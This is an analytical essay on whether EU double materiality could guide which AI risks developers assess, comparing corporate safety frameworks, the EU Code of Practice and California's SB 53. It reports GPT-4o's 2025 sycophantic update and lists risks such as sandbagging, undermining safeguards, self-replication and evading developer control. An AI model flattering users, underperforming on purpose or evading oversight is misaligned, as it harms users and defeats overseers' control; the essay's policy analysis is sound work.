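# Using double materiality to decide which AI risks a developer must assess

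## What double materiality is and what it would be used for here

Double materiality is a rule in European Union law for deciding which subjects a large company must cover in its annual sustainability report. A subject belongs in the report if the company has an important effect on people or the environment in that area, or if the subject could have an important effect on the company's finances. Accountants call the process of deciding this a materiality assessment.

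Developers of advanced AI models face a similar choice. A model might help somebody build a biological weapon, leak private data, flatter a user in the middle of a mental health crisis or put a profession out of work, and the list of possible risks is open-ended. To assess even one of them in full, a developer has to build tests, find specialists, run the model many times and debate what the results mean. No developer can do that for every risk, so somebody has to decide which ones will get a full assessment (the assessment list, from here on). If a risk is wrongly left off that list, the mistake may never be discovered, because nobody builds the test that would reveal it.

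Something like this happened at OpenAI in 2025. On 25 April the company released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. The model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff had been discussing the risk for a while, and researchers were already working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but no pre-launch evaluation tracked sycophancy. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway because trial users liked it and the results of its existing tests looked good.

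People at OpenAI knew about the risk of sycophancy, but it wasn't on the list. Even a dedicated test might have missed the problem, and sycophancy is far from the worst thing a model could do. But the list could also omit a known risk whose harm no rollback can undo.

As of December 2026, no AI developer or regulator appears to use the full double materiality method to decide which AI risks a developer must assess, so there is no track record to show whether it would produce a better list. We can still examine each part of the method and check whether a developer could carry it out in practice, whether it would pick up rare and extreme harms, and whether it would leave a record that an outsider could check.

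### What "material" means

The word "materiality" comes from accounting and securities law, where material facts are those a company may not leave out or get wrong. The best-known definition is in the US Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). National Industries had bought 34% of TSC Industries and then proposed to acquire all of its assets. The two companies sent TSC's shareholders a joint statement recommending the deal. Northway, a TSC shareholder, sued, claiming that the statement left out facts about how much control National already had and how good the terms were.

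A lower court had treated any fact that a reasonable shareholder *might* consider important as material. The Supreme Court thought this test was far too broad. It held that an omitted fact is material only if it is substantially likely that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider it important when deciding how to vote. The Court worried that managers who feared liability for every small omission might "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information".

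Accountants use essentially the same definition. They have often tried to turn it into a number, usually 5%, so that an error can be ignored if it changes a figure in the accounts by less than that. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) accepts the 5% rule as a first step but not as a complete answer, because a much smaller error can matter if it turns a loss into a profit or conceals an unlawful transaction.

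A fact is material only to someone with a decision to make, and in American securities law that person is an investor.

### The two tests

The EU's version of materiality also considers people who have no money in the company. The detailed rules are in the European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS). EFRAG, an association that advises the European Commission on reporting, drafts the standards, and the Commission adopts them. There are two versions, the original from 2023 ("the 2023 text") and a revision from 2026 ("the 2026 text"). The definitions here come from the general standard in the 2026 text, EFRAG's *ESRS 1* (2026).

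For impact materiality, a company assesses its effects on people and the environment, including those that occur through its products, its suppliers or its customers' businesses, even where it has no direct contract with the people involved. It judges harms that have already happened by their severity, and possible harms by their severity and likelihood together. Good effects count as well, but a company may not subtract them from the bad ones. If the same rule applied to AI, a developer could not set a model's benefits for medical research against the chance that it helps somebody make a pathogen.

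A matter is financially material if it materially affects the company's development, financial position, results, cash flows or the terms on which it can raise money, or could reasonably be expected to do so, whether soon or in the long term. To assess this, the company combines the likelihood of the event with the size of its financial effect. The effect may result from the company's own harmful impact, as when a regulator fines it, from a resource it depends on, or from something outside its control, such as a change in regulation.

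In November 2024, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80%, threatening their income and press freedom. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) uses the incident to show how a harm can fall on outsiders and be missing from what a company tells its investors. The harm could qualify under the impact test regardless of its effect on the earnings of Google's parent company, Alphabet. A shortage of computer chips would be roughly the reverse case for an AI developer, since it could ruin the business without obviously harming anyone outside it. Many matters would pass both tests, such as a chatbot that injures users who then sue.

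The two tests reflect a disagreement about what companies owe and to whom. According to Allmendinger and colleagues, defenders of a purely financial rule argue that harm to others eventually costs the company money through fines, lawsuits or lost revenue, so a company that reports what matters to investors will end up reporting the harms too. Defenders of impact materiality want companies to disclose risks to people even when those risks never cost the company anything. The dispute is partly moral and partly factual. If every serious harm did cost the company money, and soon enough for somebody to act on it, the impact test would be redundant.

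The name "double materiality" is slightly unfortunate, because it suggests that a matter has to pass twice. In fact passing either test is enough: under the 2026 text an impact can be material "exclusively from an impact perspective", with no financial consequence at all. In the language of sets, what the company must cover is the union of the matters that pass the impact test and the matters that pass the financial test:

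*covered = impact-material ∪ financially material*

Because passing either test is enough, adding the financial test can add risks to the list but never remove them. A developer could not exclude a danger to the public on the ground that it would cost the developer little. The rule also doesn't rank the risks, so a developer with thirty that pass and enough staff for ten full assessments could not use it to choose the ten.

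### Where the rule came from

The impact side of double materiality has the longer history in sustainability reporting. GRI, an international standards organisation founded in 1997, issued its first guidelines in 2000, and companies in many countries report under its standards. Under GRI's current definition (GRI 2021), a company's material topics are those that represent its most significant impacts on the economy, the environment and people, including their human rights.

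The EU's double version of materiality came from the wording of a 2014 directive on non-financial reporting, which required large companies to publish the information necessary for an understanding of their "development, performance, position and impact of [their] activities". In its guidelines on climate reporting (Official Journal of the European Union, *Information and Notices*, 2019), the European Commission read that phrase as containing two kinds of materiality. "Development, performance and position" meant financial materiality, mostly of interest to investors. "Impact" meant environmental and social materiality, mostly of interest to citizens, employees, communities and similar groups. The Commission called the combination a "double materiality perspective" and told companies to consider reporting on climate if it was material in either sense.

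Those guidelines were non-binding and covered only climate, but two pieces of their advice would suit an AI developer. The first is that companies should not conclude too quickly that climate is immaterial just because some of the risks are long-term. The second is that a company that does reach that conclusion should consider publishing it and explaining how it was reached. An AI developer that followed the same advice would publish its reasons for leaving a risk off the assessment list, which outsiders did not have in the sycophancy case until after the event.

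Binding law followed with the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD), which entered into force on 5 January 2023, according to *Final adoption of Omnibus I Directive simplifying CSRD and CSDDD* by the law firm CMS. The Commission adopted the first European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS) that July.

The International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), which writes sustainability standards for use alongside financial accounts, kept to the investor's point of view. GRI's *Understanding materiality can unlock accountability* (2022) classifies GRI's own standards as using impact materiality, the ISSB's as using financial materiality, and the ESRS as using both. US securities law also still uses financial materiality. The SEC has declined to write disclosure rules specific to AI and relies on the general materiality standard, so an AI developer listed in the United States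 tells its shareholders about AI risks only where a reasonable investor would care about them.

### Who has to apply it now

The CSRD covers fewer companies than the EU first intended. The Omnibus I simplification directive, in force since 18 March 2026, restricts it to companies with more than 1,000 employees and a turnover above €450 million, according to the summary in the European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)*. Companies from outside the EU are covered if their turnover within the EU exceeds €450 million. A large American AI developer could therefore be subject to the CSRD because of its EU sales.

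The standards also became shorter. XBRL International's *Revised ESRS become law* reports that the revised ESRS entered into force on 10 November 2026 and apply to financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2027. Companies may use them a year early. The evidence so far on how companies fare with the method therefore comes from the 2023 text.

EFRAG's draft of the revision cut the mandatory items of information by 61%. The European Commission then made further changes, which it explains in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2772* (2026). Under the new "top-down" approach, for example, a company may judge a whole topic from its business model and sector, without scoring each impact separately, if the answer is evident. EFRAG had also proposed that companies need not report information that is not material, and the Commission changed this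 to a prohibition with limited exceptions. The revision kept both tests and the rule that meeting either is enough.

The ESRS require companies to report, but they don't create a duty to assess AI risks. They cover ten topics, from climate change to workers and consumers, and none specifically addresses AI. The 2026 text requires companies to add whatever the standard topics leave out, so a company that finds an AI-related matter to be material has to write its own disclosure for it.

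### Deciding what to report and deciding what to assess

Paragraph 6 of the 2026 text says that, apart from reporting itself, the standards "do not mandate behaviour". A company could accurately report a terrible impact, do nothing about it and still comply with the ESRS, though perhaps not with other laws. An AI developer that borrowed the method would use it to decide what to investigate, rather than what to report. This is an adaptation that the ESRS neither authorise nor forbid, and some parts of the method will carry over better than others.

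The sorting of topics is the easiest part of double materiality to reuse. Under the ESRS, a company first identifies the topics connected with its material impacts, risks or opportunities, then decides what information to report about each. A developer drawing up an assessment list needs the first stage but can mostly ignore the second, which depends on what readers of the report would find useful. The list is instead for the developer's own decision about whether to release a model and with what safeguards.

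Mistakes also have different consequences in reporting and in assessment. A company that reports too much wastes its readers' attention, which is the problem the Supreme Court called an avalanche, and the Commission's new prohibition makes sense for that reason. A developer that assesses too much wastes the time of specialists, who are in short supply. A company that leaves a topic out of its report may still understand it well and be managing it, but a developer that leaves a risk off its assessment list may remain ignorant of it. Both kinds of error are more serious in assessment, so there is no reason to expect a cut-off that works for a report to be the right one for a testing programme.

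The deeper difficulty is that the 2026 text's standard of evidence suits reporting better than it suits choosing what to investigate. A company may rely on reasonable information that it can get "without undue cost or effort", and it need not search exhaustively. That is fair for a report, since a company can hardly disclose what it doesn't know, but a developer deciding what to investigate is using what it knows to decide where to learn more. If nobody has studied a candidate risk, the evidence on its likelihood will be thin, and a cautious analyst may well give it a low score for that reason. The low score keeps the risk off the assessment list, so a year later the evidence is just as thin. A rule for choosing what to test has to break this loop somehow, even though the loop is acceptable in a reporting rule.

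The timing of the assessment would also need to change, though this is easier. Companies revisit their materiality assessment at each reporting date to see whether anything significant has changed. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, including the sycophantic one, so a developer would have to tie the review to model releases rather than reporting dates.

EU law has a closer match for what a developer would need in the revised rules on due diligence (the duty to find, prevent and repair harm connected with one's business), which are part of the same Omnibus package. Under these rules, a company first carries out a scoping exercise, using only reasonably available information, to find the areas where harm is likely to be most frequent and most severe. It then assesses those areas in depth. According to the European Parliament's summary, the rules will apply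 only from July 2029, and only to companies with more than 5,000 employees and a worldwide turnover above €1.5 billion, or with a turnover above €1.5 billion inside the EU. Still, a developer faces almost exactly the same problem of using a brief first review to decide where a longer assessment is needed. The scoping exercise is based only on the severity and likelihood of harm, so a developer could copy it without mentioning double materiality, and would mainly be leaving out the financial test.

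## How developers choose which risks to assess today

The largest AI developers already carry out a short first review of this kind. Each publishes a safety framework, a policy that lists the severe AI risks the company tracks and what it does about them. An EU code of practice and a California statute now also constrain how developers choose these risks. Double materiality would have to replace these arrangements or work alongside them.

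### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI has the most explicit rule. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff first look for model capabilities that could lead to severe harm, using the company's own research and, where appropriate, advice from academics, independent experts, industry bodies and the US government. The bar for "severe" is high: thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. If a capability presents a real risk of harm on that scale, OpenAI may make it a "tracked category", but only if the risk meets five criteria:

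1. **Plausible.** There is an identifiable causal path from the AI capability to a severe harm.
2. **Measurable.** OpenAI can build or adopt tests of the capability that closely track the potential for the harm.
3. **Severe.** At least one plausible scenario reaches the bar above.
4. **Net new.** Nobody could bring about the same outcome with the tools of about 2021, at least not on that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker.
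5. **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can put it right.

A risk has to meet all five. In the language of sets, the list is an intersection:

*tracked = plausible ∩ measurable ∩ severe ∩ net new ∩ (instantaneous ∪ irremediable)*

Double materiality includes a risk that passes either of its two tests, while OpenAI requires a risk to meet all five of its criteria. OpenAI's rule is therefore more likely to leave out risks that belong on the list, and double materiality is more likely to include risks that don't. Suppose each of OpenAI's criteria wrongly rejects one in ten of the risks that belong. If the mistakes are independent, such a risk meets all five criteria with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%. With two tests of the same quality, a risk that ought to pass both would fail both, and so be left out under double materiality, only 1% of the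 time. These figures are invented and real mistakes are not independent, but an extra criterion can shorten OpenAI's list but never lengthen it.

The first criterion requires a causal path but sets no minimum probability, so it does not exclude rare and extreme harms merely because they are unlikely. OpenAI also recognises that it may need significant safeguards against harms that have never occurred.

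The fourth criterion is also sensible. It keeps specialists from spending months on a danger that a search engine already poses. The fixed baseline matters because, if OpenAI compared each model with the previous one, small steps could add up to a large new danger without any single step counting as new.

The second criterion is harder to defend. The other four concern the harm and how it would come about, while this one concerns how well the risk can be measured. OpenAI has an obvious reason for including it, since a developer can't keep a promise to measure a risk at every major release if nobody knows how to measure it. But the criterion can also keep a risk off the list because the science is immature, which makes the risk more likely to stay unstudied.

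OpenAI's answer is a second list, of "research categories". These are capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not meet the criteria. OpenAI commits to work out how the harm might happen, to develop better measurements and to share summaries of its findings where feasible. The 2025 framework tracks three categories (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and has five research categories:

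- long-range autonomy, or carrying out a long series of harmful actions without human direction;
- sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test;
- autonomous replication and adaptation, in which a model survives, copies itself and acquires resources;
- undermining safeguards;
- nuclear and radiological weapons.

The measurability criterion can help take even a very severe risk off the tracked list. Few harms are worse than a nuclear explosion, but OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks from the tracked list to the research list in 2025. It pointed out that fissile material is hard to get, which makes the harm less likely, and that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, which makes the risk hard to measure. OpenAI still trains its models to refuse high-risk weapons queries and tests the refusals, but an outsider who saw only the tracked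 list would find chemical weapons on it and not nuclear weapons.

When OpenAI tracks a capability, it tests for it before each covered release and sets two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them even during development. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity, which therefore needed stronger safeguards. Research categories have no thresholds, but a finding in one can still change what OpenAI requires of a model that is dangerous in a tracked area.

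The fifth criterion excludes harms that build up slowly and can still be remedied. OpenAI dated this version of the framework 15 April 2025, ten days before it released the sycophantic update to GPT-4o. Even if staff had applied the criteria perfectly, sycophancy would have stayed off the tracked list. It could plausibly hurt people, and OpenAI could have built a test for it, but the harm was gradual, the update could be rolled back, and nothing suggested thousands of deaths or grave injuries. OpenAI says its other safety work covers many harms that don't meet the criteria, but it doesn't offer a comparable rule for choosing among them.

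### What changed at OpenAI in 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI announced a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to show how the company meets its legal obligations (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI said the *Preparedness Framework* was still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The new framework has a much lower threshold and covers risks of severe harm, including risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage in a single incident. The *Preparedness Framework*'s threshold for economic damage is at least a hundred times higher.

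The lists also differ. The 2026 document has four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats (CBRN); harmful manipulation; and loss of control. This puts nuclear and radiological risks back on the list, though OpenAI again says that they need classified research and focuses mainly on biology and chemistry. Self-improvement, which was its own tracked category in 2025, is now part of loss of control. OpenAI therefore has two lists in force, with different bars, and acknowledges that the two may define catastrophic risk differently.

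The five criteria may not last. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* as Astra approached the Critical threshold. OpenAI was still using that threshold in September. Its November post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, describes the containment and monitoring at each stage of a model's life, from research to internal use to public release, and is organized by those stages rather than by category of risk.

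### Google and Anthropic

Google's list is similar to OpenAI's second one. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) covers three forms of misuse: CBRN, cyber attacks and harmful manipulation. A fourth domain covers both misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) and models that speed up machine learning research.

Google describes how it arrives at the list but gives no criteria like OpenAI's. Staff consider a wide range of risks, drawing on the company's internal risk classifications, its experts, outside research and their own knowledge of the models. They then analyse which could be significant or severe. Google says it chose the four domains because "early research" suggests that such risks are most likely to arise there. That may well be right, but an outsider cannot tell from it which other domains Google considered, or how close any of them came to being included.

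Within each domain, Google identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then defines the minimum capabilities a model would need for each path. It calls these "critical capability levels". In April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" for harms that are significant but less than severe, so far only for CBRN and for misalignment and machine learning research. A developer can therefore have more than one cut-off, with lighter duties at the lower one. Neither OpenAI's five criteria nor the double materiality rule provides for this.

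Anthropic's list is the shortest on misuse. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in its present version, 3.4, in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed that version as current on 2 December. It has four thresholds:

- helping people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons;
- replacing the scarce experts needed to develop new ones, with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19;
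- misaligned AI systems with enough access and autonomy to carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely;
- automated research in fields where fast progress could threaten international security.

Anthropic's policy sets no threshold for cyber attacks, nuclear weapons or the manipulation of the public. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and says it wants the policy to focus on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most. Other documents cover lesser harms and legal requirements that go further, so Anthropic may still assess a risk that this policy leaves out.

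Ease of measurement affects Anthropic's choices too. The fourth threshold mentions energy, robotics and weapons development, but for now Anthropic tests only for the automation of AI research. It chose AI research partly because such research could speed up all the other threats, and partly because it is "more tractable to assess" than the other fields.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and has promised that each one will include its criteria for deciding which catastrophic risks it assesses. Readers can therefore dispute the criteria as well as the results. They can do the same with OpenAI's five criteria, but Google's one-sentence reason gives them little to dispute.

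### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks specific to those models. The Code of Practice of July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed. The Code's Safety and Security chapter has a procedure for identifying risks, with an open part and a fixed part.

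In the open part, the developer first lists risks that could stem from the model. Appendix 1 gives five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Its examples include the concentration of power and risks to public mental health, privacy and democratic processes. The developer must consider general evidence such as research and past incidents, what it knows about this model and similar ones, and relevant information from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

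The developer then analyses the sources and nature of each risk on the list. The sources include what the model can do, what it tends to do and how people will get access to it. To be systemic, a risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. Other features, such as the speed of the harm, its tendency to cascade and the difficulty of reversing it, count in favour but are not required. The developer uses this analysis to decide which risks are systemic.

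Every signatory must assess four fixed risks, whatever it concludes from its own analysis: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. For every systemic risk, fixed or added, the developer writes scenarios of how the harm could occur, then carries out a full assessment.

Speed and irreversibility are conditions in OpenAI's five criteria but only considerations in the Code, so a slow and reversible harm can still qualify under the Code. The Code also doesn't require a risk to be measurable, so a developer that cannot yet test for a systemic risk must still assess it with whatever evidence is available. Developers could at least have considered sycophancy under the Code's open part as a risk to public mental health, though they might not have classified it as systemic.

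The open part is weak at its last step because the Code gives features to consider but no score or rule for combining them. Two honest developers could examine the same risk and disagree about whether it qualifies. The published lists suggest that the open part has so far added few risks. The four categories in OpenAI's 2026 document are exactly the four mandatory ones, and Google's four domains are nearly the same. Both companies may have run the full procedure and found nothing else that qualified, or they may have started from the mandatory list and stopped there.

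### California's definition

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk practices while giving government bodies the power to verify what they say. New York and Illinois have adopted similar approaches.

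The companies have a free hand over method, but the statute defines the risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon;
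- carrying out a cyber attack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition also uses the word "material", but it relies on numerical thresholds rather than specifying who the risk must matter to. In American securities law, that person is the reasonable shareholder.

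California's definition is wider than OpenAI's five criteria in one respect and narrower in another. It would cover a chemical attack that killed 60 people, which falls far short of OpenAI's threshold of thousands. But it requires the harm to come from a single incident, so it excludes harms that happen to one person at a time, however many there are. If a chatbot drove 10,000 people to serious self-harm in separate conversations, the total would be 200 times the statutory figure, but the definition would probably still not cover it.

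A numerical definition is easy to apply after a disaster, but somebody still has to judge beforehand what is foreseeable, and the numbers don't help with that.

### The same risk on different lists

The table compares the lists. "Listed" means only that a document names the risk, and the amount of testing for listed risks varies considerably.

| Risk | OpenAI, 2025 framework | OpenAI, 2026 framework | Google | Anthropic | EU Code | SB 53 |
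|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Tracked | Listed | Listed | Two thresholds | Mandatory | Covered |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research only | Listed | Listed | No threshold | Mandatory | Covered |
| Cyber attacks | Tracked | Listed | Listed | No threshold | Mandatory | Covered if the model acts without meaningful oversight |
| Harmful manipulation | Left out | Listed, no tiers | Listed, exploratory | No threshold | Mandatory | Not covered as such |
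| Loss of control | Research only, in parts | Listed | Listed as misalignment | One threshold | Mandatory | Covered |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Tracked | Under loss of control | Listed | One threshold | Under loss of control | Not covered as such |

Chemical and biological weapons are the only risk that every column treats as a full member of the list. Harmful manipulation varies the most.

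OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025 and did not make it a research category either. It said that persuasion risks don't fit the five criteria in its framework, which is meant for harms that meet its definition of "severe", but it did not go through the criteria one by one. It also said that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". That is a reason to think OpenAI cannot fix the problem alone, but not that the problem is small. OpenAI continued to study persuasion, prohibit political manipulation with its products and investigate influence operations, all outside the framework.

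Thirteen months later, harmful manipulation was on OpenAI's other list, with influence operations and election interference as examples. OpenAI did not cite new evidence that the danger had grown. It wrote the second document to meet legal requirements, and the EU Code requires developers to assess this risk, so the law is by far the most likely explanation. OpenAI has capability tiers for the other three categories and estimates the severity and probability of their harms. For manipulation, it has no tiers, calls its approach exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. That argument has some merit, because an influence campaign depends on thousands of accounts and messages that no test of a single model would reproduce. But under this approach, a risk can be on the list and still get little assessment before launch.

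Google, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to the risks it assesses in September 2025, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Google DeepMind (2025) said it had also sharpened its critical levels in that update to identify the threats that need the most rigorous treatment, so it evidently thought manipulation could be one of them. The critical level for manipulation describes a model that can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, with additional expected harm "at severe scale".

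Google agrees that this kind of harm is slow, but treats that as a reason not to impose security measures that would hinder innovation. Slowness therefore affects only how Google responds to a risk already on its list, whereas OpenAI's fifth criterion can keep a slow risk off the list. Considering slowness only when choosing a response seems better, since a slow harm can still be very large.

Google has also tried to measure manipulation. In a study that Google DeepMind (2026) described in March, researchers recorded participants' attitudes and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group used no AI, one used a model with explicit steering, and one used a model without it. The researchers then measured attitudes again and observed participants' behavior. They assessed how well the model's manipulation worked and how readily the model tried it. The experiment's conditions were very different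 from those of an election, and Google calls research on severe manipulation "nascent". But the study weakens any claim that the risk cannot be measured at all. Google had put manipulation on its list of risks before the study.

Anthropic has no threshold for manipulation of the public. Its policy does treat manipulation as a sign of misalignment. Evidence that a model lacks the propensity to deceive or manipulate its users would support the case that it won't commit sabotage. As a signatory of the Code, Anthropic must still assess the wider risk of manipulation for EU purposes. In California, a campaign that swung an election would not by itself be a catastrophic risk, because it need not kill anyone or damage property, and swaying voters is not one of the three kinds of conduct.

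The companies and lawmakers disagree about whether the damage has to be physical or financial, whether it has to happen quickly, and whether assessing a risk should wait until there is a good test for it. Double materiality would settle some of these disagreements. Its impact test covers effects on people even if nobody dies. Severity depends on how serious, widespread and hard to remedy those effects are, so harm would not have to happen quickly to count. The test would not determine how bad a manipulated election is compared with a chemical attack.

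### What reviewers found

Researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk, scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria in 2025. They took the criteria from risk management in older safety-critical industries and grouped them under four headings, including risk identification. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would still have scored only 52%.

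Nearly all the companies lacked a systematic way to identify unknown risks. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers in its *AI Safety Index*, has an indicator for risk identification that is separate from how well a company analyses the risks it has already chosen.

The SaferAI researchers graded only what companies had written down, and a company may do more or less than it publishes. The documents they graded date from 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its policy and OpenAI published its second framework. But the finding about unknown risks fits the current lists, which differ mainly over a handful of well-known dangers. Double materiality would not by itself reveal unknown risks, because both of its tests apply only to risks that somebody has already proposed.

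## Drawing up the list of candidate risks

A candidate risk is a proposed risk that a developer has not yet decided whether to assess in full. The ESRS rules on how hard a company must look for candidates are fairly lenient. An AI developer that copied these rules unchanged could easily overlook a danger that has not yet hurt anyone.

Under EFRAG's general standard, a company first works out what it does, whom it does business with and whose interests it affects. It then identifies its actual and potential impacts, good and bad, before judging which are material.

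An AI developer trains models, runs them in data centres, uses them internally and sells access to them. Its business relationships extend from the people who label its training data to the software companies that build products on its models. If it considered only its customers, it would miss people who are affected without ever using its products, such as somebody whose face appears in a fake sexual image or somebody who lives beside a data centre.

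Companies usually identify candidate risks through their own risk management and due diligence, contact with affected people, statistics, scientific data, expert advice and the experience of peers. Peers are a doubtful source for AI developers because few companies work at the frontier and their lists are already similar. A developer that copied a competitor's list would tend to miss the same risks.

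### Top-down and bottom-up

The 2026 text then offers two approaches. In the bottom-up approach, a company examines its impacts, risks and opportunities one by one. In the top-down approach, it assesses whole topics and can stop as soon as its strategy, sector, locations and value chain (the businesses that supply it and those that use or resell what it makes) make the answer evident. For example, no study is needed for a law firm to conclude that its microplastics are immaterial, or for an oil company to conclude that climate change is material.

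If the answer isn't evident, the company must assess the matter specifically. It also needs to look more closely where more detail could reasonably be expected to change the conclusion. It may use the top-down route for some topics and the bottom-up route for others.

On either route, the company must focus on areas where material impacts are "deemed likely to arise", given its strategy, sector, business relationships, activities and similar factors. It doesn't have to assess every possible impact, or quantify anything if a qualitative analysis is enough to reach a reasonable conclusion.

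One advantage of the top-down route is that a company can judge the impacts within a topic together. Suppose a chatbot harms the mental health of 10,000 users in twenty different ways, each affecting 500 people. A developer that treated these as twenty candidate risks might find each too small to assess, but it would find them much harder to dismiss if it considered them together.

The disadvantage is that a developer can dismiss a topic just as quickly as it can accept one. IBR-IRE's *EC Delegated Regulation on Revised ESRS vs EFRAG Technical Advice* (2026), a comparison by the Belgian institute of company auditors, predicts that companies will be able to trim their detailed registers of impacts. Reviewers would then look mainly at the quality of the top-down reasoning and at whether the company assessed less obvious topics more specifically. For an AI developer, the less obvious topics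 matter most here, because it would consider obvious ones such as privacy without a special procedure.

### Where AI fits among the ESRS topics

Five of the ten ESRS topics are environmental: climate change, pollution, water, biodiversity, and resource use. Four concern people: the company's own workforce, workers in its value chain, affected communities, and consumers and end-users. The tenth is business conduct.

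Many AI risks fit on this list. The consumers and end-users topic covers privacy, personal safety, the protection of children and non-discrimination, so it includes the risk that a chatbot leaks private data or encourages a teenager to self-harm. If a customer replaces its call-centre staff with a model, those staff are workers in the developer's value chain, a topic that includes secure employment. A data centre's electricity use falls under climate change.

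The fit is worse for the most extreme risks. If a model helped someone release a pathogen, most of the victims would be neither consumers of the model nor members of a community near the developer's operations. It would be more natural for the developer to write its own topic for such risks than to stretch "affected communities" to cover everyone on Earth.

The 2026 text provides for company-specific topics. A company that adds one must consider whether readers can compare its disclosure over time and with others in the same sector, and it may borrow from existing frameworks. A developer could therefore create a topic called "loss of control" and define it as other developers do. But it would have to think of this unaided, because the standard list includes microplastics but nothing that would lead a developer to consider that it might lose control of a model.

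*Artificial Intelligence as an Emerging Risk Dimension in Corporate Sustainability Reporting* (2026), by three researchers at the University of Maribor in Slovenia, examines what companies do with this freedom. The researchers read the reports of twenty large companies for the 2024 financial year, all based on the 2023 text. The sample had one company from each of four sectors (telecommunications, financial services, pharmaceuticals and retail) in each of five EU countries. For AI, data governance and cybersecurity, the researchers checked whether each report acknowledged the risk, described who was responsible for it, disclosed policies, included the risk in risk management or the materiality assessment, and gave any indicators.

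Only two of the twenty reports identified AI as a source of risk, while thirteen covered cybersecurity and nine covered data governance. Most companies presented AI as an opportunity, and even those that carried out a double materiality assessment rarely treated it as a separate material topic. They usually included it under digitalisation or innovation. On average, the banks disclosed 50% of the items the researchers looked for, and the retailers disclosed 8%.

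These companies mostly use AI rather than develop it, and a supermarket that uses it to forecast demand may be right to leave AI risks out of its report. The Maribor researchers did not check whether the missing risks were material, so their study cannot show that the method failed. They also chose the sample to compare sectors and countries, not to represent European companies in general. Still, the results are what one would expect if companies mostly report the risks they already have a department for. Cybersecurity and data protection have long been regulated, and the researchers suggest that companies often discuss them instead of the wider risks of AI.

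### Risks with no track record

Suppose a developer that sells a chatbot and a coding agent uses the top-down route. It is in the software business, most of its customers are offices, and it operates in stable countries. An analyst can easily identify privacy and security risks from these facts, because every software company that holds customer data faces them. It is much harder to identify the risk that a model will evade monitoring or copy itself to somebody else's servers. That requires facts about the model, namely how it behaves in training, what tools it has, and who is watching it.

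A company has to analyse its strategy, and a strategy of building systems that carry out long tasks without supervision makes loss of control a fairly obvious topic. Under the 2026 text, companies are also expected to treat scientific research as information available without undue cost or effort. How much effort is undue depends partly on a company's size, resources and technical readiness, so a large developer with its own safety researchers would have no excuse for ignoring published research on loss of control.

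This reply works for loss of control in 2026, when the subject has a literature and is on most developers' lists, but not for a danger that nobody has written about yet. It also depends on who does the analysis, since a sceptic and a worrier could look at the same business model and find opposite conclusions "evident".

The phrase "deemed likely to arise" could also lead a company to leave out risks that are unlikely but severe. A model might have a 90% chance of being used by scammers to rob 1,000 people and a one-in-1,000 chance of contributing to ten million deaths. The second risk has an expected toll of 10,000 deaths, but an analyst who looked only for likely harms would list only the scams. The company also considers severity when it scores risks, but it scores only those already on the list.

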